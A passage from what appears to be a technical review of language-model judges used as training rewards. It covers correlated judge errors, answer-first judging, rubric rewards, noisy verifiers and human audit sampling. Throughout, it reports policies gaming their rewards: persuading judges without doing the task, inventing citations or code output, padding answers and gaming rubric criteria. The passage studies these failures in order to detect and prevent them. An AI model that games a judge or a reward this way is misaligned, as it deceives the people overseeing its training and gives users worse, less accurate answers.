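Using the panel as the reward made matters worse. In three runs that did this, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share that Qwen3-14B accepted, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change.

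Judges also share errors on answers that nobody has optimised against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with labels from 100 people for each question. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where fewer than one would be expected from independent judges. Kohli summarises the overlap with a standard formula from survey statistics:

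effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder version of the same problem, in which ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

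### Making the judge answer first

The standard prompt in Zhou's experiment already told the judge to solve the problem independently. A stronger version told it to work out the answer before scoring and to reject the candidate when uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

The remedy is to make the judge write "My answer:" and a number before it makes any comparison, and to let it accept the candidate only if the two numbers match. In the example with the rolls, the judge would write 18 and have to reject 26. With this rule, the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the candidate throughout.

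That figure comes from the 128-question sample and amounts to about one wrong answer, so the true rate could be as high as 6%. A larger test supports the original figure. Zhou had the same model solve all 1,319 test questions without seeing the candidate answer, and accepted a candidate only if it matched the model's answer. This method accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before training and 1.0% after, along with 97% of the correct ones.

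The argument for why this works is short. If the candidate has no influence on the judge's own answer, the judge can accept a wrong candidate only by arriving at the same wrong number. To do that, it must have made a mistake itself. Therefore

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when acting as a judge, which puts the limit at about 7%. The measured rate is lower because two separate mistakes seldom produce the same number.

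The limit is also a test of independence. A false-positive rate of 71.9% is far above the 7% limit, so the judge that was only told to recompute can't have been comparing the candidate with an independent solution. From the excess, 0.649, Zhou calculates that at least 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats (1.2 bits) of information passed from the candidate into the judge's supposed solution. This assumes that the judge solved the problem before comparing, as instructed, because otherwise there was no solution for the candidate to influence.

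Zhou attributes the improvement to independence, but extra reasoning may account for some of it. The same model got 21% of the problems right as the policy and 93% as the solving judge, so the judge was evidently allowed more reasoning. In the Gemma experiment, the solving judge had reasoning switched on and could use up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256. Giving both judges the same reasoning setting and token limit would show how much of the improvement comes from independence.

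Using the solving judge as the training reward prevented the inflation. Across three Qwen runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. In three runs with the Gemma policy and Qwen3-4B as the solving judge, the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5%. Accuracy stayed roughly flat in both cases, and it had changed little with the true key. Zhou has not shown that the solving judge makes a policy better at mathematics.

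A judge that solves every problem in effect produces an answer key, much as R-Zero's majority vote does. If a model's answer key is 93% accurate, a developer could skip the judging and train the policy directly on that model's solutions.

### When the remedy applies

The answer-first rule helps only if the judge can solve the task. Zhou tried it on the programming problems, again choosing from 16 programs for each. The rule cut the gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 58.8 to 63.7 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

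A judge that grades against its own wrong answer will also reject correct ones, and the limit above does not prevent this. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of task. A judge that saw only the answer flagged 20% of correct answers as faulty. When it also saw the question, but had no source to check against, it flagged 54%, apparently because it came up with its own answer and used that as the key.

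The judge's mistakes must also differ from the policy's. Zhou's limit uses the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy gets wrong, and these may be the hardest ones. If the policy is wrong on 80% of questions, a judge that is wrong on 7% of all questions can approve at most about 9% of the policy's wrong answers. If the policy improves until it is wrong on only 10%, the same judge could approve up to 70% of the remaining errors, even though the total gap would still be small, at no more than 7 points.

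Finally, a program must check whether two answers match. This is easy for numbers but hard for essays, since two good essays can have almost nothing in common. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests before it reads the candidate answer, but leaves this for later work.

### Reported gains from self-assigned reward

An earlier experiment seems to contradict Zhou's. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained models on verdicts given without an answer key and reported real improvement. Their method, RLSR (reinforcement learning from self reward), uses a frozen copy of the model as judge. The judge sees only the final answer, so the policy can't raise its reward with a persuasive explanation.

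The first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in 7 × 3 − 2 = 19. Simonds and colleagues tried four judging prompts with Qwen2.5-7B. The policy learned to exploit three of them, and its measured reward diverged from its true performance. Training with the fourth and most explicit prompt worked about as well as training with a program that checked the arithmetic, and both improved on the starting model by about 20%.

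The researchers could tell the good prompt from the bad ones because they had that program, which they used to check the reward but not to compute it. Without it, all four runs might have looked successful.

They also trained the model to solve integrals. After allowing for formatting problems, its initial accuracy was 54%, and the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates were both about 10%. Zhou's formula then gives

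gap = 0.46 × 0.10 − 0.54 × 0.10 = −0.008

The judge's pass rate was therefore almost equal to the true accuracy, although the ceiling would have allowed a gap of 46 points. The ceiling is consistent with both experiments but doesn't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The false-positive rate explains this much better. It was about 10% here, compared with 65% for Qwen3-4B before training. The 10% is approximate because the checking program failed some correct solutions for their formatting and the rate rose gradually during training.

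The tasks probably account for much of the difference. To check a Countdown answer, a judge only has to do the arithmetic. To check that the integral of 2x cos(x²) is sin(x²), it can differentiate the answer, which is easier than finding it. A school word problem has no such shortcut, so the surest way to check an answer is to solve the problem again.

This also limits where Zhou's remedy makes sense. In another test, Simonds and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge a model that was better at integration. On problems from a qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, GPT-4o scored 42% and the model scored 50%. Training on GPT-4o's verdicts raised the model's score to 67%. If GPT-4o had been required to solve each integral first, it would probably have rejected many correct answers that it could have verified by differentiating them.

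In the most ambitious RLSR run, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the practice problems, solved them and judged the results. Its score on the same exam rose to 43%, which the researchers describe as an 8% improvement, and then levelled off. They suggest that the frozen judge had become the bottleneck. The exam has only 20 problems, so the model's one-point lead over GPT-4o means little.

Longer training may also reveal problems that a short run misses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews rewards that models generate for themselves, mostly from majority votes or their own confidence. It describes one majority-vote run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within some 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In a large study of such rewards, every one collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that majority voting helped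 only a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. These rewards differ from a judge's verdict, and these results don't show that the RLSR runs would have collapsed.

A limited outside check can make a large difference. In one experiment covered by the review, a majority answer had to pass a proof check in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can verify. Across three models, training with this check worked as well as training on the true answers.

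## Stronger judges and rubrics as training rewards

Zhou's answer-first rule doesn't help with essays or medical advice, so for these developers can use a judge that reasons before it scores, or give the judge a rubric that leaves it less to decide. Both methods tend to improve verdicts on fixed test sets, but that improvement doesn't make a judge safe to train against.

### Small judges that copy a larger one

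*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as a "gold-standard" judge. It scored answers to general user requests on a scale of 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce its scores. These smaller judges then supplied the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Finally, GPT-OSS-120B graded the policies on 1,000 requests held out of training. Because the smaller judges were trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, a policy that scores well with a smaller judge but poorly with GPT-OSS-120B has exploited an error in the imitation.

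Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges began by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's own reasoning and scores on about 164,000 examples. They then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

judge's reward = 1 − (predicted score − GPT-OSS-120B's score)² ÷ 81

A judge that predicts 6 when the right score is 9 receives a reward of 0.89, and an invalid score receives −1. This second stage mostly taught the judges to stop producing badly formatted output.

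Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on 738 examples, using a coefficient that is 100 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The table compares each judge's agreement with what happened to the policies.

| Judge | Agreement | GPT-OSS-120B's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Severe reward hacking |
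| 8B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 86.0 | Severe reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |

A judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B didn't predict how its policies turned out. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but its policies failed. Two of the reasoning judges had almost equal agreement, at 86.0 and 85.9, but produced opposite outcomes. The training reward didn't predict the outcome either, because nearly all the policies ended up with close to the maximum score from their own judge. Among the judges without reasoning, larger ones delayed the reward hacking and allowed a higher peak, but neither a larger judge nor a penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it.

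The 738 test examples came from the same collection as the judges' training data, and, as in the earlier bias tests, the answers did not come from a model trained to satisfy a judge. Imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning may help a judge with the unfamiliar answers that a policy produces during training. A judge that learns only the scores can rely on any feature that often accompanies a high score, whereas one that learns the reasoning may treat an unfamiliar answer more as GPT-OSS-120B would. Longer reasoning also helped. Judges that wrote an average of 43 tokens led to worse reward hacking than those that averaged 200, and judges that averaged 982 gave the best policies overall. These results show that imitation and length matter, but the explanation given here for the effect of imitation is still a guess.

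A judge that closely copies GPT-OSS-120B also copies its weaknesses. Under the reasoning judges, the policies' grades rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and found that it had learned to persuade judges without doing the task. This also worked on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to a baseline model's in about 90% of comparisons.

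That result put a small, old model above Gemini 2.5 in the creative writing ranking. The benchmark uses different prompts and compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one separately, so the policy had found a weakness that judges share. The policy's win rate on the benchmark's difficult prompts was only 39.1%, but a version trained with a pairwise judge reached 86.2%. Liu and colleagues rewrote GPT-OSS-120B's instructions several times to block the behaviour but failed each time.

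When the policy was trained with the weaker judges, the researchers could see the reward hacking in GPT-OSS-120B's grades. The policy trained with the reasoning judges got high grades from the same model, and the researchers discovered its reward hacking by reading the outputs. A developer who audited that policy only with a stronger judge would have missed the problem.

### What rubrics promised

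The rubric given to the 14B judge was a late addition to a method that others had already tested more fully. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposed scoring open-ended answers against a checklist written for each prompt. Their company, Scale AI, supplies data for training models. A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria, and a judge decides whether the answer meets each one:

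reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. A criterion about a common mistake has a weight of 0.9 and is met if the answer avoids the mistake. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. That version worked better overall, although it doesn't show how much each criterion contributed.

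Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. They tested the trained model on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
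| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics helped, especially when their author had a good answer to work from. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. But GPT-4o-mini also graded the finished models in the main comparison, so part of the gain may come from answers that suit GPT-4o-mini. The relative improvement over the judge's overall score was at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

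### Credit for criteria that the answer did not meet

Rubric-based training can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, separated these failures by first changing the judge while keeping the same rubric, then removing the rubric.

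The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one pair of runs and GPT-OSS-120B in the other. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the same answers against the same rubrics but played no part in training. On individual criteria, the panel members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another. They still treat the panel as a stronger reference and not as the truth.

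Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria, according to the panel's majority. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%. The false-positive rates are higher, because they exclude criteria that the answers met.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the previous check. They calculated the percentage of these new credits that all three panel members rejected, giving more weight to more important criteria.

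| Domain | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

A rising rate of wrong credits doesn't by itself prove that the policy is exploiting the judge. When a policy stops improving, few new credits are deserved, so the judge's ordinary inconsistency accounts for a larger share of them. But inconsistency alone wouldn't make GPT-4o-mini's reward keep climbing while the panel's levelled off. The medical policy's HealthBench score also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score was still improving at the last check. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong credits under GPT-4o-mini.

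The researchers grouped 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In an invented example, the criterion for a patient who develops a rash is "Tells the patient to stop the tablets and call a doctor, because the rash may be an allergic reaction."

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of what the criterion required. Here, the answer might say to call a doctor but not to stop the tablets.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer left unstated. The answer might give both instructions without mentioning an allergy.
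- In 29.4%, the judge accepted something too general or merely related, such as a paragraph about rashes and medicines.

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each error before the errors were grouped, so these distinctions come from a model. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Training seems to have made the judges' usual mistakes more frequent without adding new kinds. In nearly a third of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion combined two requirements and the answer met only one. Splitting such criteria in two might prevent many of these errors, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

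They did find a warning sign that needs no panel. The policy writes ten answers to a prompt while it can see the rubric, and the researchers compute how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same text without the rubric as with it. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap was closest to zero in the middle of training, and in all four runs this point came within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training reward peaked at or near the end every time, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Four runs are little evidence for a general rule, though, and a measure based on the rubric can't detect what the rubric omits.

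### Faults that the rubric doesn't mention

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Nine require particular facts, and one requires that the answer contain no false statements. A short, accurate answer with five of the facts scores 0.6. A long answer with all nine facts and one dangerous falsehood scores 0.9, so even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly will give the worse answer a higher reward.

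The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used were about this unbalanced. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that require an answer to include something had 90.2% of the weight, and those that check correctness or forbid something had 8.6%. During training on the medical questions, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and prohibition criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

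The researchers then asked the panel to compare answers from the original model with those from the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

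Judges without a rubric have biases too, so their preference may be wrong. But the trained policy's answers had grown much longer, and in Soumik's tests more judges favoured length than disliked it, which would have helped the trained policy. The longer answers also contained more incorrect claims. These findings are correlations from one run per combination of domain and judge, and the comparison with human experts covered individual criteria rather than whole answers.

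The better judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Without the rubric, the panel's rating of overall medical quality fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to faults, adding specific prohibitions or revising the rubric during training, but leave these for later work. A gate like the one in Yu, Wang and colleagues' routing system could give the long answer in the example no reward. But the judge would have to check every claim itself, which is much harder than detecting whether a fact appears in the answer.

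### Training with twelve different judges

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about imperfect judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models on HealthBench and on legal and financial questions from PRBench, a benchmark with expert-written rubrics. They screened 52 possible judges and chose 12 to use in training. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then separately graded the trained models, and the researchers averaged the results.

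The errors came from the judges themselves and were not injected at chosen rates. The judges disagreed with the three reference models on about 15% to 48% of the criteria in HealthBench's hard set. The table gives some of the results on that set.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the references | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
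| GPT-OSS-120B | 82% | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | 76% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Gemma 4 26B was as good a judge for training the 8B policy as the larger Gemma, despite its lower agreement. Across the three subjects, the 8B policy trained with it finished an average of 1 percentage point behind the result with the best judge in each comparison and gained 95% of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6.

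Choosing the least expensive judge with at least 80% agreement cost even less, but it left the policy 2.7 points behind on average and 6.2 points behind on the full mixture of HealthBench tasks, where the policy achieved less than half of the available improvement. The researchers picked both options after seeing results, so these figures may overstate how well the options work. They also didn't train a policy with any of the three reference models, so the study can't show how much a frontier judge would have added.

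Training with some judges clearly failed. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 235B had similar agreement as judges. They credited 83% and 87% of the criteria that deserved it, and about 70% and 67% of their credits were right. Yet the 8B policy scored 0.08 after training with Qwen3 8B as the judge and 0.29 with Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 8B was that policy's own base model, but training with it also ruined the 1.7B and 4B policies, so self-judging can't be the whole explanation. Plesner and colleagues don't know the cause. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the 1.7B policy's average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

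The smallest policy was generally less robust. On the mixed HealthBench tasks, only 3 of the 11 judges that completed a run raised its score above the untrained model's 0.29. "Good enough" therefore describes selected judges with the 8B policy much better than cheap judges as a whole.

The study also wasn't designed to find reward hacking. On PRBench, answers grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit with every judge, and the researchers can't tell how much of the extra length was useful. The reference models graded with the benchmarks' rubrics, so they couldn't have detected the loss of quality that Mahmoud and colleagues found by grading without the rubric. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no errors, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be several percent.

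### Errors that average out and errors that pay

Suppose 40% of a policy's answers are right, and a judge accepts all of them along with a third of the wrong ones. The judge might accept wrong answers at random, or it might accept exactly those that contain an invented citation. In both cases it accepts 60% of the answers, and its false-positive rate is 33%. Group-relative training, however, treats the answers very differently:

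| Type of answer | Average advantage if the errors are random | Average advantage if citations fool the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| Wrong, with an invented citation | −0.54 | +0.82 |
| Wrong, without one | −0.54 | −1.22 |

If the judge's errors are random, every kind of wrong answer earns less reward on average than a right one. If citations fool the judge, a wrong answer with an invented citation earns as much reward as a right answer and may be easier to learn. As the model invents citations more often, the judge's false-positive rate rises. The formula in *Rate or Fate?* gives the same result for both kinds of error.

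An earlier study by three of the same researchers tested the random case directly. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. With probability p, they reversed every result for a whole group of answers, so passes became failures and failures became passes. This exactly reverses each advantage, A, so on average

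expected advantage = (1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

The average signal falls to 60% of its original strength at p = 0.2, though it still points in the right direction, and falls to zero at p = 0.5.

The policy scored 0.890 without corruption and stayed within 1 percentage point of that at corruption rates from 5% to 20%. The loss was 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%, and it became substantial at 40%. These are averages over a few runs, and the uncertainty range at 20% includes a loss of nearly 3 points. Reversing 10% of individual answers instead of whole groups lowered the final score from 0.883 to 0.863, probably because it makes wrong answers look better than right ones in the same group.

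Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with model judges that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. They did only one run with each judge, and the judges differed in how often they erred as well as in the kinds of errors they made, so these results can't establish that repeatable mistakes caused the lower scores.

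Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied the kind of error in isolation by adding known faults to an otherwise perfect checker. They trained policies to add and subtract decimal numbers.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Mostly slower learning, with a similar final result |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, with a similar final result |
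| Accepts answers that are close to correct | Levels off early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

In *Checking the Checkers*, the word "Certainly" led to a final accuracy of 64.3% and "python" to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. The results differed because policies that began with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, while those that used "python" wrote some code and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing the word. A common word with a negative average led to collapse, but a rare one tended to disappear before the policy could exploit it.

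The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training would go. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but training went worse because the reward consistently pushed the policy toward that side.

Wrong rejections did less harm because a policy gains no reward by repeating a rejected answer. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then to do the arithmetic, so the rejections delayed learning but didn't stop it.

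An error can also repeat on one task without spreading to others. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the incomplete test suites in Zhang's study raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on the stricter tests. A program that passes one weak test suite is of little use on the next task, but an invented citation could earn reward on thousands of prompts.

### Do the findings conflict?

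Differences in the errors, the length of training and the final test explain most of the apparent conflict. Plesner and colleagues graded their HealthBench policies after about 100 steps. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and Liu and colleagues' policies took 700 steps or more to find what worked on GPT-OSS-120B. Step sizes differ between studies, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but a shorter run gives a policy less time to find a judge's weaknesses. Even the GPT-4o-mini run kept three quarters of its gain at step 450, so researchers who looked only at HealthBench scores might have considered that judge good enough too.

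*Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies, concludes that an error's effect depends more on whether the policy can find and repeat it than on how often it occurs. This fits the controlled experiments well, but it's less certain that it explains Plesner and colleagues' results with twelve judges, because they didn't measure which errors were scattered and which were repeatable. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that train a policy use a Qwen model.

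Developers may not know in advance which of a judge's errors a policy will exploit. In one experiment described in the review, researchers planted eight biases in rubric judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but not the other two.

Corrections for random errors don't solve this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust training for known false-positive and false-negative rates. Their adjustments improved results, but *Checking the Checkers* reports that one of them failed in a later study where the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. No study in the review had tested these corrections on errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

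Egashira and colleagues had more success by switching between the faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker once every 10 steps rescued most of the runs that had levelled off, but the collapsing run needed it every second step. The policies usually kept the rewarded word and learned to combine it with correct work.

Medical advice has no perfect checker like the one for arithmetic, and Liu and colleagues' results show the danger of using a stronger judge instead. Human review would take a lot of work. Plesner and colleagues' HealthBench runs produced 960 answers per step, so reviewing every tenth step of a 100-step run would mean reading 9,600 answers, which would take 800 hours at five minutes each.

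## What a random sample of human checks can establish

Few developers can have people read thousands of answers at every stage of training, but a random sample of a few hundred can rule out any common fault. Suppose a reviewer checks n outputs chosen at random. If a share f of all outputs is wrong, then

chance of finding no error = (1 − f)ⁿ

If the error rate is about 1%, a reviewer has about a 5% chance of finding no errors in 300 random checks. A reviewer who finds none can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. When n checks find no errors, this bound is approximately 3 ÷ n.

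| Share of outputs with the fault | Chance that it appears in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 29,956 |

DeepSeek's R1-Zero run produced more than five million answers. A fault in 1 of every 10,000 answers would occur more than 500 times, but 300 random checks would miss it 97% of the time. Finding it reliably would take 30,000 checks, or 2,500 hours at five minutes each, and more if reviewers overlook some faults.

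The bound on the error rate hardly depends on the total number of outputs, so 300 checks give about the same bound for five million outputs as for 100,000. But the bound applies only to the outputs the sample was drawn from, so an error-free sample from this week's model sets no limit on the error rate of next week's model.

If the sample contains errors, their share of the checks is an estimate of the overall error rate. Three errors in 300 checks give an estimate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%.

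### Choosing which outputs to check

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection, and the share of errors in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole. A stratified sample divides the outputs into groups, draws at random within each group and weights each result by the group's size:

estimated error rate = (share of outputs in group 1 × error rate found there) + (share in group 2 × error rate found there) + …

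In suspicion-driven sampling, the reviewer looks only where errors seem likely, for example at outputs that a judge has flagged.

In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 outputs, a judge has flagged 1,000. Of the flagged outputs, 30% are wrong, as are 2% of the other 9,000. The batch therefore contains 300 + 180 = 480 errors, a rate of 4.8%. The table shows what a reviewer could expect from 300 checks.

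| Sample | Errors found | Estimate for the batch | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 14 | 4.8% | 1.2 points |
| 150 flagged and 150 unflagged, weighted | 48 | 4.8% | 1.1 points |
| 300 flagged | 90 | None | – |

Checking only flagged outputs finds the most errors, so it suits someone who wants to repair them. It can't give an error rate for the batch, because the 9,000 unflagged outputs could contain any number of errors, and the overall rate could be anywhere from 3% to 93%. The stratified sample can give an estimate, but only with the weights. The unweighted rate, 48 errors divided by 300 checks, would be 16%, more than three times the true rate.

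A reviewer can also check suspicious outputs more often and still estimate the total number of errors, provided that every output has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Suppose each flagged output has a 15% chance of selection and each unflagged output has a 1 in 60 chance. Each error found among the flagged outputs then counts as 1/0.15, or about 6.67, errors, and each one found among the unflagged outputs counts as 60. Finding 45 errors among the flagged outputs and 3 among the unflagged ones gives 300 + 180 = 480, the correct total.

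Stratification can reduce precision if the reviewer divides the checks badly among the groups. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, by the model's stated confidence. Because the test has an answer key, they could simulate thousands of small audits and compare each with the true accuracy of 80.54%. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points when each group's share of the checks matched its size, and 4.56 points when every group received the same number. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points.

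Several models in the study were strongly overconfident. This doesn't bias such an audit, because it uses stated confidence only to form the groups and relies on the human checks to measure accuracy within each one.

### How many checks the mathematics experiment needed

In Zhou's experiment, a model judged mathematics answers and learned from its own verdicts. After training, about 79% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong. Competent checks of five randomly chosen accepted answers would almost certainly have found at least one error, because the chance that all five were right is 0.21⁵, or about 1 in 2,400.

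Those five checks would show that the judge was unreliable, but not that training had made it worse. About 72% of the accepted answers had been wrong before training. To detect a change between two checkpoints (saved versions of the policy), a reviewer needs roughly this many answers from each:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Detecting a rise from 72% to 79% therefore requires checking about 600 accepted answers per checkpoint.

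A sample of all the outputs needs far fewer checks than a sample of accepted answers alone. Most accepted answers were wrong from the start, so their error rate had little room to rise. The larger change was that the judge rejected far fewer wrong answers, which a reviewer can see only by checking rejected answers too. In the first of Zhou's three runs, the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) rose from 65% to 91%. To detect that rise, the formula requires 36 wrong answers per checkpoint. About four in five outputs were wrong, so a random sample of about 50 would usually contain enough.

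The same 50 checks also measure accuracy. If 10 of the answers are right, the true accuracy probably lies between 10% and 34%, far below the judge's pass rate of 94%. The checks provide much less information about the true-positive rate, because only those 10 correct answers would count toward it.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Once people have measured a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, a short calculation can correct its pass rate on a new batch. Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides of Zhou's pass-rate formula, then dividing by the difference between the two rates, gives the share of correct outputs, a:

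a = (pass rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works for Zhou's untrained model, where the judge passed 71.6% of answers:

a = (0.716 − 0.651) ÷ (0.964 − 0.651) = 0.21

The true accuracy was also 0.21. After training, the pass rate was 93.8%. A developer who kept the old error rates would calculate

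a = (0.938 − 0.651) ÷ (0.964 − 0.651) = 0.92

The true figure was 0.20. A result above 1 would have been an obvious sign of a problem, but 0.92 looks like the result of a successful training run.

The formula assumes that the judge treats wrong answers in the new batch the same way it treated those in the calibration sample. Training broke this assumption by making the policy's wrong answers more convincing. A calibration is therefore no longer valid after training optimises the policy against the judge, even if the judge stays the same.

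New labels would give current error rates, but the formula would still be less useful. In the first run, the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates fell from 0.313 to 0.059 during training. Because the formula divides by this difference, a one-point error in the pass rate would change the estimate by about 17 points, compared with about 3 before training. A reviewer who has to check new answers anyway would do better to count how many are right.

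### When calibrating a judge saves human work

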